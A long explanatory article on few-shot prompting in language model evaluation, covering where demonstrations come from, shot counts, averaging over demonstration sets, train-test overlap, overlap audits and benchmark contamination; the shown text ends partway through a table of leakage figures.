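# Few-shot demonstrations in language model evaluation: where they come from, how many to use, and whether results carry over to new datasets

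## What is a few-shot prompt, and what does its score measure?

A few-shot prompt contains several solved examples of a task followed by an unsolved case, which a language model completes. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far, and it produces an answer by adding one token at a time. People use few-shot prompts to have models perform tasks. Researchers also use them to measure models, by running the same kind of prompt over hundreds or thousands of questions with known answers and reporting the share the model gets right. A person or a procedure chose the examples in the prompt, and a different choice might have produced a different score. A reader therefore needs to know where the examples came from, how many there were, and whether the result would hold with other examples or on another dataset.

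### The parts of a prompt

A short prompt for sorting restaurant reviews might look like this:

```
Decide whether each review is positive or negative.

Review: The soup was cold and the waiter forgot us twice.
Sentiment: negative

Review: Best dumplings I have had in years.
Sentiment: positive

Review: The room was cramped, but I would happily come back.
Sentiment:
```

The first line is the instruction. The next two items are demonstrations (also called "exemplars", "shots" or "in-context examples"), each a review with its correct label. The third review is the test item. The evaluator knows its label but leaves it out of the prompt. The recurring field names and line breaks form the template, which the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as task-specific text with slots for the input. The prompt ends after the last "Sentiment:" so that a label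 is the natural next token.

The number of demonstrations is the shot count, k. Here k = 2, and without the two solved reviews the prompt would be zero-shot (k = 0). "Few" doesn't mean a fixed number. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same structure of base prompt, fixed demonstrations and evaluation instance, with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations. The context window, the longest text a model can process at once, sets the maximum.

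One example is the prompt for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects that *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced. The prompt opens with a sentence naming the subject, continues with up to five solved questions with options labeled A to D, and ends with the test question and the word "Answer:". The evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four letters as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the model's choice, so the model does not have to write anything.

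In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the name in-context learning to a model's adapting to a task from the text of its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning, the older method, changes the weights, typically using thousands of labelled examples or more. In-context learning leaves nothing in the weights, so the evaluator has to supply the demonstrations again for every test item. "Learning" may be too strong a word, since Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model picks up a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. Jurafsky and Martin also use the term more broadly, for any improvement in prediction as a prompt gets longer, even if the prompt contains no demonstrations.

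### Why base models need demonstrations

Developers train a base model only to continue text. They make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on instructions paired with suitable responses. The difference matters for evaluation because a sensible continuation of a question need not be an answer. Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which a user asks for a French translation of a hotel complaint. A base model may respond with another English sentence that extends the complaint, because that is a plausible next sentence in an English review.

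Demonstrations narrow the range of likely outputs. After two reviews that each end in a one-word label, the most likely text after the third "Sentiment:" is another one-word label, which a scoring program can find. Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) give this reason for using few-shot prompts in *APTBench*, a benchmark that tests base models on pieces of software-engineering and web-research work. They say base models often struggle with instructions and format constraints, so most of the benchmark's tasks include three demonstrations to make the outputs extractable. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) cites a similar report from Galeshchuk and colleagues but did not test this itself. Without demonstrations, a low score from a base model is hard to interpret, because the model may have been unable to tell a good review from a bad one, or it may never have produced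 anything the program recognised as a label.

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for language model evaluation, gives two reasons to score base models even though most users only meet tuned ones. Developers want to know how promising a base model is during its training and before they commit to further tuning, and others have to choose between base models to build on. For an instruction-tuned model, the instruction alone can often specify the format, which makes k = 0 a practical option. Even then, an example can clarify a vague instruction. Brown and colleagues mention the request to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash", which would puzzle a person too because it doesn't specify what the table should contain or how it should look.

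### Splits, pools and sets

Datasets for machine learning usually come in three parts. Developers fit a model on the training split, compare variants and make choices on the validation split (also called the development split), and compute the final score on the test split. *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, requires that developers not use the test split to make any choice about the model. The best-scoring of many variants often did well by chance, in which case it often performs worse on new data than on the data used to choose it.

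Few-shot evaluation fits no weights, so the training split supplies the demonstrations instead. Evaluators still use the validation split to choose the prompt's wording and the number of demonstrations, k. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) use the term "tuned few-shot learning" for evaluations that make these choices with many additional labelled examples. In true few-shot learning, evaluators must make them using only the few examples provided.

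Papers are inconsistent in how they name data splits. MMLU's "few-shot development set" holds demonstrations, and a separate validation set is used to choose settings. Jurafsky and Martin recommend searching for the demonstrations that most improve performance "on a test set", which would have to be a validation set in the Edinburgh usage.

The demonstration pool is the collection of labelled examples from which demonstrations may come, and those that appear together in a prompt are the demonstration set. A selection rule determines how the set is chosen from the pool, whether at random, by hand, or by similarity to the question. A pool of 1,000 labelled reviews contains about 8 trillion different sets of five, and each set can appear in 120 orders.

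In MMLU, the pool and the demonstrations drawn from it are nearly the same thing, because each subject's pool contains five questions and a five-shot prompt uses them all. Gu and colleagues instead picked five demonstrations by hand from each task's training split, choosing them for quality and a balance of labels (not four As and one B). Everyone who adopts their standard uses the same five. That makes results easier to reproduce, but it also means that the whole field may be testing models with just one of the vast number of sets that could be drawn from the pool.

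### What the score belongs to

Suppose the evaluator runs the review prompt over 500 test restaurant reviews and the model labels 430 of them correctly. The resulting score of 86% measures the model together with the prompt's wording, the demonstrations, their number and order, and the rule for extracting an answer. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper behind the benchmark HELM, uses the term "adaptation" for turning a language model, together with training examples, into a system that can make predictions. The score belongs to that system. Gu and colleagues call a statement of the form "model X scores Y" on a benchmark "generally uninterpretable" when these details are missing. For one science benchmark, they found that some sources published scores based on 25 demonstrations and others used none, and that some didn't fully specify how they had scored the answers.

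The extraction rule is the easiest of these components to overlook. If the model continues the review prompt with "mostly positive", a program that accepts only an exact label marks the answer wrong, while one that searches the output for a label marks it right. A third approach compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token, so the word "mostly" doesn't affect the score.

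A model's score on multiple-choice questions can also depend on how the evaluator determines its answer. The evaluator can show all the options and compare the probabilities of their letters, as in MMLU, or leave the options out and compute the probability of each answer's full text after the question. Longer texts tend to have lower probabilities, so evaluators often correct for length. In an invented example, "iron" has a log-probability of −4 and "a mixture of iron and nickel" has −9, so "iron" is recorded as the model's answer. Dividing each figure by the answer's number of words gives −4 and −1.5, which changes the same model's recorded answer to "a mixture of iron and nickel". In practice, evaluators divide by the number of tokens or characters, or compare the answer's probability with and without the question in front of it.

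A little notation keeps the components apart. Let M be the model, D the demonstration set as an ordered list, and T the test set, with n questions xᵢ and their correct answers yᵢ. The score is then

S(M, D, T) = (1/n) · Σᵢ score(answer of M to xᵢ after D, yᵢ)

where, for plain accuracy, each term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Since D is an ordered list, it already contains both the order and k, which is its length. The wording and the extraction rule do not appear in the notation. They stay fixed in the background, and two values of S are comparable only if they match. M needs some care as well: *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) ran some of its models with their numbers rounded to 8 bits to save memory, and its authors warn that this may introduce small differences from the full-precision versions.

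Evaluators care about T mainly as a sample. If future questions come from the same distribution, S estimates how well the same system would do on them. According to the University of Edinburgh notes, that assumption is usually wrong because the world changes.

### What averaging over demonstrations means

Now keep M and T fixed and redraw D from the pool m times. Each draw gives a complete score over the whole test set, and the average is

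S̄ = (1/m) · Σⱼ S(M, Dⱼ, T)

Three draws might give 0.72, 0.80 and 0.85, with an average of 0.79 (these figures are invented too). The average describes the model under a selection rule, a pool and a value of k, and it estimates what a fresh draw would score on T. It doesn't show how much the score varied with the demonstrations, which here was 0.13 between the best and worst draws. Somebody who plans to use one fixed prompt needs S for that prompt. For comparing two models, S̄ is usually better, because the result should not depend on which reviews happened to be drawn. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), a benchmark for extracting information from scanned documents, notes that a conclusion from a single demonstration set can partly reflect the chosen examples, and asks evaluators to report the exact demonstrations.

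Perez and colleagues define their target more broadly, as the expected loss (the average error) over both the training examples and the evaluation data, and they also treat the order of the examples as random. Evaluators approximate such averages in several ways. HELM runs each of three demonstration sets against every test item. *Order Matters* (2025) separates the contents of D from its order by testing ten sets in ten orders each, all on the same 500 held-out examples, for a total of 50,000 answers per model and dataset.

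Another design draws a new set of demonstrations for every test item, as Brown and colleagues did for GPT-3. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) notes that 3,000 model calls can cover either 1,000 questions under three prompts each or 3,000 questions with a different prompt every time. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025), which compares models of DNA with models of text, also redraws the demonstrations and the question together, and always takes the question from outside the demonstration set. Drawing a new set each time averages over D and T in one pass, but no single set is used on the whole test, so we can't tell from the scores how good or bad any particular set was.

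### Three ways for test information to get in

All of this assumes that the answers in T did not influence the system being tested. People often use "leakage" for three different ways this assumption can fail.

If the pool overlaps with T, the selection rule can pick a test item as a demonstration. The model can then copy that item's answer from the prompt.

An evaluator who tries several wordings or demonstration sets on T and reports the best score is using test results to choose the prompt. This can inflate the score even if no test item appears in the prompt. According to lecture notes from Georgia Tech, a test set whose results affect a choice has become a validation set, and its results are biased toward optimism.

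M's training data can include test items. This is contamination, which *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) defines as any leakage that gives a signal for the correct label of at least one test example.

The first two are test leakage in the strict sense. They enter through D or the choices behind it, and the evaluator controls both. Contamination enters through M, and an outside evaluator often cannot inspect the training data. Palavalli and colleagues define contamination more narrowly than loose usage does. They do not count training on a dataset's training split as contamination of its test split, even though it generally raises the score. In general, they also do not count exposure to test questions without their answers.

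## Why are demonstrations taken from the training split?

Every demonstration includes its answer. If evaluators drew demonstrations from the test split, some test questions would appear in their own prompts with the answers, and the model could score by copying. Drawing from the training split prevents this as long as no item is in both splits. It also resembles how people use few-shot prompts, since someone with a handful of labelled reviews, for example, wants labels for new ones. For some datasets, evaluators have no choice because the publishers keep the test answers private. When Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on benchmarks with private test sets, they got submissions to the test servers working for only three and reported development-split results for the rest.

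### How much copying can add

Suppose a test split has 200 items and a model's true accuracy on them is 70%. The evaluator puts the same eight test items in every prompt and then scores all 200. If the model copies every answer it can find in the prompt, it gets all eight of those items right, where it would otherwise have averaged 5.6. The expected rise is

8 × 0.3 / 200 = 0.012

or 1.2 percentage points, for a score of 71.2%.

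Drawing eight test items at random for each question gives the same expected rise. Each question then has a 4% chance (8 in 200) of being among its own demonstrations. When it is, the model's chance of answering correctly rises from 70% to 100%, so the average gain is 0.04 × 0.3 = 0.012.

Taking demonstrations from the test split inflates scores far more when they are chosen by similarity search. This method picks the items most similar to the question, and the most similar item in the test split is the question itself. The prompt then always contains the answer, so a model can score 100% by copying it, without knowing anything about the task.

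One formula covers all of these cases:

rise = p × (c − a)

Here a is the model's true accuracy, c is its accuracy when the prompt contains the answer, and p is the share of questions that appear in their own prompts. A model that copies perfectly has c = 1, and one that copies less reliably gains less.

A rise of 1.2 points is smaller than the standard error of a 200-item test, which is about 3.2 points at this accuracy. But copying can only raise the score, whereas sampling error can raise or lower it. The rise also grows with k, reaching 15 points with 100 demonstrations from the same 200 items. Weaker models gain more. With eight demonstrations, a model at 50% gains 2 points and a model at 90% gains 0.4, so the overlap makes the two look closer than they are.

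### What GPT-3's developers did

For most tasks, Brown and colleagues drew demonstrations at random from the training set for each question they scored. The демonstrations had to fit in a context window of 2,048 tokens, which usually had room for 10 to 100. Many of the models they compared with GPT-3 had been fine-tuned on labelled training data for the task, so the demonstrations didn't give GPT-3 a kind of labelled data that those models lacked.

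Two datasets, LAMBADA and StoryCloze, had no labelled training split. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and StoryCloze asks for the right ending to a five-sentence story. The researchers drew demonstrations for both from the development split and scored the model on the test split. This is as safe as using a training split because the demonstrations and the scored items still come from different parts of the dataset.

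Taking demonstrations from the validation split is not always safe, because evaluators often score models on that split when the test answers are private. Gu and colleagues do this for six of the ten tasks in OLMES, their evaluation standard. For those six tasks, demonstrations taken from the validation split would overlap with the scored questions. Demonstrations need to come from a split that isn't used for scoring.

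The original Winograd dataset, in which a model must work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, was harder to handle because it came as a single set. Brown and colleagues drew the demonstrations from that same set, and they don't mention excluding the question being scored. If they left it in, the effect was probably small. With ten demonstrations drawn from 300 sentences (invented figures), a model at 90% accuracy would gain a third of a percentage point.

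### Leaving out the scored question

The obvious fix is leave-one-out drawing, in which the pool for each question contains every item except that question. This makes p zero, so the model can't copy the answer from a solved version of the same item, even when demonstrations are chosen by similarity search. Leave-one-out drawing is awkward with a fixed demonstration set, because the evaluator needs a substitute whenever one of the set's own items is scored. A simpler solution is to leave the eight demonstrations unscored and report accuracy on the other 192 items, which in effect makes the eight a small training split.

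Leave-one-out drawing excludes the question itself from the demonstrations but not questions that closely resemble it. WinoGrande, a larger dataset in the style of Winograd, consists of twin sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. In one pair, Sarah is a better surgeon than Maria, and the model must decide who always gets the easier cases (Maria) or the harder cases (Sarah). If the first sentence is a demonstration and the second is the question, the model can answer correctly by switching to the other name. Random drawing would rarely select a question's twin as a demonstration, but similarity search almost always would.

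DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, has a milder version of the same problem because several of its questions can share a passage. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study of contamination in base models, includes a DROP prompt whose first two demonstrations are about the same American football game. If a scored question were also about that game, the prompt would already contain some of the game's facts, worked out in the demonstrations. To prevent this, evaluators would have to leave out the whole pair or passage.

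Leave-one-out drawing also makes the right answer slightly less common in the pool of demonstrations. If a dataset has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, removing a positive one to use as the question leaves 99 positive and 100 negative. A program that always guessed the pool's most common label would therefore be wrong on all 200 questions. The effect is negligible for eight random demonstrations, since an average of 3.98 share the question's label, compared with 4 in a balanced pool, but it matters more when the pool is tiny.

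### Benchmarks without a training split

The Winograd problem still comes up with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems in which the model writes the body of a Python function. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tests base models on all 164 problems, using three fixed demonstrations taken from the same set. If these stay in the prompt when the model is tested on them, it sees the solutions to three of the problems it has to solve. By the formula above, that would add about 0.4 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, which scored 76%. The most it could add for any model is 1.8 points, if the model would otherwise have failed all three.

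It is less clear whether the demonstrations for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning subtasks, are also among the scored examples. Evaluators usually give three demonstrations per subtask, each with a chain of thought (written reasoning before the answer). The evaluation framework EvalScope keeps these in a predefined prompt file for each subtask. *TuringLLM* (2026), a technical report on a language model from the carmaker Xpeng, uses three demonstrations per subtask and reports scores on 6,511 examples, but doesn't state whether the demonstrations are among them. Even if all 81 were, they would make up 1.2% of the total, and a model at 88% accuracy would gain only about 0.15 points by copying their answers from the prompt.

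The same report also omits the source of its demonstrations for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its evaluators put five worked examples in the prompt and scored all 448 questions in the main set. If the five came from that set, having their answers in the prompt would add 0.6 points to the score of a model at 50% accuracy.

Evaluators can also take demonstrations from outside the dataset. For AIME 2026, a mathematics competition for school students, *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) used a four-example prompt from an earlier project, Minerva. For GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school arithmetic problems, evaluators often use chain-of-thought demonstrations that researchers wrote by hand rather than took from any split.

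### Fixed, sampled and hand-picked sets

Since GPT-3, most protocols no longer draw new demonstrations for every question. MMLU, for example, uses five fixed questions per subject, which makes 285 demonstrations for 14,042 test questions. According to Gu and colleagues, this fixed prompt has made MMLU results more reproducible than those of many other tasks. They are still not fully reproducible, because evaluators format the prompt differently and some sample their own demonstrations.

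HELM samples three sets of demonstrations from the training split, normally five per set. Running all three takes three times as many model calls as running one, but gives some idea of how much the score depends on which examples were sampled.

Gu and colleagues picked their demonstrations by hand partly to balance the labels, since random draws can be lopsided. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, one in sixteen random sets of five demonstrations will have the same correct letter at least four times. A model might then favor that letter on every question in the test.

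Many evaluators leave these decisions to software. EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness is an open-source program for running benchmarks, and its task settings specify which split supplies the demonstrations and which sampler picks them. One sampler takes the first n items in file order, so everyone using the same file and n gets the same demonstrations. *ShopX* (2026), a paper on a shopping model, used this sampler for GSM8K and took five validation examples for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

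Taking demonstrations in file order is arbitrary, but it does not give a random sample. In the WinoGrande prompt that *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* prints, the first two demonstrations are versions of the same sentence about Ian eating Dennis's menudo, so the five demonstrations cover at most four situations. Xpeng's evaluators took items 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 from a small WinoGrande training split, probably to avoid such pairs.

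### One model, six published scores

Published scores for the same model can differ widely when evaluators follow different protocols. Gu and colleagues collected scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from six sources and added their own. Five of the six give a score for Llama 2 13B, a base model from Meta. They are the Open LLM Leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, the papers that introduced Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Falcon, and Meta's model card for Llama 3. These are the results for that model:

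| Where the score appeared | Demonstrations | Options shown in the prompt | Length correction | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 25 | no | by characters | 59.4 |
| Llama 2 paper | 0 | no | by characters | 49.4 |
| Mistral 7B paper | 0 | probably not | unclear | 48.8 |
| Falcon paper | 0 | no | probably by characters | 49.4 |
| Llama 3 model card | 25 | yes | none | 67.6 |
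| Gu and colleagues | 5, hand-picked | yes | none | 67.3 |

The scores span almost 19 points, but demonstrations can't explain all of that. The leaderboard and the Llama 3 model card both used 25 demonstrations, and their scores differ by 8.2 points. The main documented difference between their setups is whether the model saw the answer options. When the options were shown, scores with 25 demonstrations and with five hand-picked ones differed by only 0.3 points. The 10-point gap between the leaderboard and the Llama 2 paper is better evidence that demonstrations help, since both hid the options and corrected for length in the same way. However, their prompts may have been worded differently.

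The protocol can also change which model looks better, or by how much. Llama 3 8B scored 60.2% on the leaderboard, less than a point above Llama 2 13B, but 78.6% on the Llama 3 model card, where it led by 11 points.

### Fixed or redrawn?

A fixed set of demonstrations is easy to publish and check. Every model gets the same prompt, so a difference between two models' scores cannot come from one being given better demonstrations. But the set may suit one model more than the other, and testing on more questions doesn't correct for that.

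Suppose accuracy varies between random demonstration sets with a standard deviation of 4 points (another invented figure). An evaluator who uses one random set has that 4-point uncertainty whether the test has 200 questions or 20,000. Averaging over three sets, as in HELM, reduces it to 4/√3, or about 2.3 points. If the evaluator instead draws a new set for each question, the effects of good and bad sets mostly cancel out. For a model at 70% accuracy on a 1,000-question test, the standard error from the demonstrations and the questions together is then about 1.4 points.

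Redrawing the demonstrations is therefore the better way to estimate how a model does with a typical set, and it can be just as reproducible if the evaluator publishes the random seed or the prompts. A fixed set is reasonable for testing a prompt that somebody will deploy, or for tracking one model during training, when the prompt should stay the same from week to week. For ranking models, several fixed sets are a good compromise, because every model still gets the same prompts and the evaluator can check whether the ranking changes between sets.

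### Who still uses demonstrations in 2026

Few-shot prompts remain standard for base models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, calls them a common way to evaluate such models, and technical reports from the same year bear this out. There is much less agreement about the number of demonstrations:

| Benchmark | *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* | *TuringLLM* | Vollmer |
|---|---|---|---|
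| BIG-Bench Hard | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| MMLU | 0 | 5 | 0 and 5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| DROP | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| HellaSwag | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5 | 0 | 0 |

All of these figures are for base models. Only BIG-Bench Hard uses the same number of demonstrations in every report, so scores from different reports are no easier to compare than the ARC-Challenge scores above. Comparisons within each report are sounder, because Xpeng's evaluators gave every model the same demonstrations in the same order, and Vollmer ran every model with identical prompts and scoring programs.

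Some tests of base models use no demonstrations. Vollmer gives none for HumanEval+, where the start of a function already shows the model what to write, or for LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long documents. Solved examples in LongBench v2 would take up space needed for the documents.

The usual practice is less clear for instruction-tuned models. Some developers still give them demonstrations. For example, *MobileMoE* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a report from Meta on small models for phones, uses the same shot counts for its base and instruction-tuned models. Tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, are set up quite differently. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives each agent it runs on Terminal-Bench a task description and a computing environment to work in, and mentions no demonstrations.

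## What can still leak when demonstrations come from the training split?

Training and test splits often share questions, so demonstrations from the training split can still contain test answers. Even if the splits don't overlap, the model may have already learned the benchmark when it was trained.

### Near-copies in the training split

Many dataset builders collect one large set of items and split it at random. If the set contains two versions of a question, one can land in the training split and the other in the test split. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, checked three datasets split this way. No question appeared twice word for word. But when annotators compared 1,000 test questions from each dataset with training questions that had similar answers, they found that 27.5% to 33.6% of the test questions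 had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training split. For example, the test question "where are the cones in the eye located" paraphrases the training question "where are cone cells located in the eye".

Overlap can be even higher in datasets generated by a program, because the program may produce few different items. *StepGame* (2022) reports that in bAbI, a set of short artificial stories with questions, 23.2% of the test samples for task 17 are also in the training set. For task 19, the count covers only the question and the sentences needed to answer it, and 80.2% of these pairs also occur in the training set. That count ignores differences in the irrelevant sentences, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

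The same paper introduces a replacement dataset with far more possible items. A story with one spatial relation has 10,400 possible versions, and a story with two has more than 23 million. The new splits overlapped by 1.09%, all among the one-relation stories.

### Why similarity search makes overlap worse

Evaluators use similarity search because relevant demonstrations can raise scores, but it tends to find these copies, while random selection rarely does. If each overlapping question in task 17 has one copy among the 10,000 training samples, and the evaluator draws eight demonstrations at random, the chance that a given question's copy is in the prompt is 8 in 10,000.

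The formula for copying, rise = p × (c − a), still applies if p is the share of questions that have a copy in the prompt. With random selection, p is 0.232 × 0.0008, or about 0.0002. A model with 60% accuracy that copies perfectly gains less than 0.01 points. If similarity search finds every copy, p is 0.232 and the same model gains 9.3 points.

Separating the training examples from the test items does not prevent leakage if the training split contains near-copies of test items. *From Noisy Retrieval to Decision Evidence* (2026) describes a typical safeguard, in which the evaluators separate the two sets before picking the eight training examples that share the most words with each question. The search can't return the test item itself, but it can return a near-copy. AI agents that search the web face the same problem with a much larger pool. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar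 and colleagues (2025) describe agents whose searches turn up the test question, or a near-duplicate, together with its answer.

A near-copy can also lower a score if its answer is different. *WinoGrande*'s twin sentences are built that way, and *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports a measured example from NQ-Swap, a dataset of paired examples with opposite labels. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. When a random split separated the pairs, the probe's accuracy on held-out examples was 0.244, well below chance. Keeping each pair together raised it to 0.56. The experiment didn't use demonstrations, but a model that copies the label of the most similar demonstration would make the same mistake. In the formula, c is then smaller than a, and the rise is negative.

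### How far a lookup can get

A simple way to see how much overlap matters is to answer the test without a language model. For each test question, Lewis and colleagues had a program find the most similar training question and return its answer. They compared this lookup with trained systems, including BART, a language model they fine-tuned on the training split, and Fusion-in-Decoder, which reads 100 retrieved Wikipedia passages. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions, a dataset of search-engine queries:

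| System | All questions | Paraphrase in training split | Only the answer in training split | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour lookup | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |

You can't tell from BART's overall score that it could answer almost no new questions. The drop from left to right probably overstates the effect of overlap, though, because questions in the last column tend to have rarer answers.

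Overlap also helped a team in the CheckThat! 2025 competition, where systems had to rewrite messy social media posts as short claims for fact-checkers. In *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025*, Pramov, Ma and Patel (2025) noticed that many test posts were identical or nearly identical to posts in the training and development splits. One post, about Mike Pence unfollowing Donald Trump on Twitter, appeared word for word in both places. Its two reference claims were worded differently, but both said that Pence had changed his banner picture to one of Biden and Harris.

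The team therefore built a system that first searched the training and development posts. If the closest post was similar enough, the system submitted that post's claim unchanged. Otherwise, it gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the three most similar posts and their claims as demonstrations. The system came first in seven of the 13 languages with training data and second in English. Seven other languages had no training data, so the team used fixed English demonstrations and finished between third and fifth. The ranks don't separate the benefit of reusing claims from that of better demonstrations, and the competition was different in each language.

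Pramov and colleagues could not tell whether the overlap was a mistake. People often repost the same text, so a real fact-checking service would see many repeats, and looking them up would be sensible. The score is then a fair estimate for that service, but a poor estimate of how well the system rewrites a post that nobody has checked before.

### How an overlap audit works

In an overlap audit, the evaluator compares each test item with every item in the pool and records the highest similarity. Pairs above a chosen threshold are suspected near-copies. The evaluator should read them, remove the real matches from the pool and score the model again.

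One common measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. Here it is for three of the duplicates that Lewis and colleagues found, and for a pair of WinoGrande twins:

| First text | Second text | Jaccard similarity | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| who plays max voice in a goofy movie | who does max voice in a goofy movie | 0.78 | yes |
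| when will the 2018 oscar nominations be announced | when are the oscar nominations for 2018 announced | 0.60 | yes |
| who led the conquest of the incas in south america | conquistador who defeated the incan empire in peru | 0.21 | yes |
| Sarah and Maria sentence with "easier cases" | the same sentence with "harder cases" | 0.87 | no |

A threshold of 0.8 would miss all three duplicates and flag only the pair with opposite answers. *soft contamination* discusses semantic duplicates more generally, meaning items that have the same content but don't share sequences of words.

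This matters when interpreting an audit that finds no leakage. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?*, Zhao, Fountas and Wang (2026) tested an agent on chess questions using notes compiled from videos. They compared the 110 test questions with 174 training questions and 2,564 subtitle passages on four measures: Jaccard similarity, shared two-word sequences, a comparison that gives rare words more weight, and a version of that comparison designed to detect related topics. No test question reached 0.8 on any measure.

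That is good evidence against copied text but weaker evidence against paraphrases, because all four measures start from the words in the texts. The average test question had a Jaccard similarity of 0.39 with its closest training question, well above the 0.21 for the two questions about the conquest of the Incas. Some similarity is expected, since both splits cover the same 12 chess openings.

*Dr. Free* (2026), a paper on training search agents, uses a lower threshold of 0.6 but also requires a shared answer, which excludes most pairs like the WinoGrande twins. Of 51,713 test questions, 25 met both conditions. The researchers read the pairs and found that only four asked for the same fact. This design is better than a high threshold alone, but it would still miss the Inca pair. Lewis and colleagues found such pairs because they searched by answer and had people judge the questions.

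When an audit finds overlap, the next step is to measure its effect. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) reports that 32.5% of the prompts in MT-Bench and 23.7% of those in AlpacaEval 2.0, two tests of chat models, had a match at 0.8 or above in the source collection for its training data. The researchers removed the matches, retrained the model and concluded that overlap did not explain their method's advantage. Few-shot evaluators can delete the matches from the demonstration pool and rerun the prompts without retraining. Deleting the matching test questions instead would change the test's difficulty, making the old and new scores hard to compare.

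### What a clean prompt cannot undo

Auditing the demonstration pool can only find leaks in the prompt. If a model learned the answer to a test question during training, replacing the demonstrations doesn't remove that answer from its weights. A model that would otherwise score 70% gains about 3 points if it has memorised a random tenth of the test answers, wherever the demonstrations come from.

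Training a model on the benchmark's training split causes a different problem. Suppose a model has trained on 10,000 labelled reviews and then sees five of them in a prompt. The test reviews may still be new to it, so its score can be a sound estimate of how well it labels reviews. But the score doesn't measure how well the model learns the task from five examples, because it had already trained on 10,000. Comparing it with a model that never saw those reviews would partly measure the difference in training.

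Li and Flanigan (2023) named this problem in *Task Contamination*. They tested 12 models, from GPT-3 to open models of early 2023, on 16 classification datasets and compared each score with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common label. Models beat this baseline more often on datasets released before their training data was collected than on later ones, both with and without demonstrations. The researchers also tried to get models to produce examples of the tasks, which they would have taken as a sign of exposure. They could not do so in 51 pairings of a model with a later dataset, and in only one of those did the model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin.

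The later datasets might have been harder. Li and Flanigan tried to rule this out by dropping tasks known to be difficult, and they found no correlation between a dataset's age and the accuracy of fine-tuned models on the rest. Their search of training data is less convincing. Alpaca, a model built on Meta's LLaMA, had eight examples of a sentiment task in its instruction data and beat LLaMA on that task by 14.6 points. But it also beat LLaMA by 24.2 points on a task for which the search found no examples, so instruction tuning must have helped in other ways. All these models are long out of date, and the result for the 51 combinations is weak evidence of what current models can do on new tasks.

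Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied a broader set of practices in which developers use knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training. They show that this distorts comparisons between models, though they don't consider it malpractice. Newer models appear to get higher MMLU scores than older ones from the same amount of computation. According to a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that advantage disappears when researchers adjust for training on the test task.

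### Base models that wrote out the test

In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* provided much more direct evidence that test items themselves had entered training data. Four public base models received few-shot prompts from 20 benchmarks. An evaluation program normally stops the model once it has answered, but in this study the models continued to a fixed length. A base model that has just finished one question tends to write another in the same format.

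Some of the new questions were real test items. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, given three solved programming problems and problem 66 of HumanEval, answered it and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, with their reference solutions. It also reproduced a typo in the original, "examble". After a question from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it wrote 15 more, of which 14 matched test items completely.

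The detection rule is strict, requiring a single generated item to contain the full question, any options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer. It allows differences in capitals and spacing, but not paraphrases or a different program that does the same job. It also excludes the question being asked and the demonstrations.

They then calculated what they call an Anti-Hack score by marking every leaked item wrong and leaving the number of items unchanged. The first four columns of figures below give the percentage of each test that leaked, and the last two give average scores over all 20 benchmarks:

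| Base model | HumanEval | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | GPQA | Original average | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
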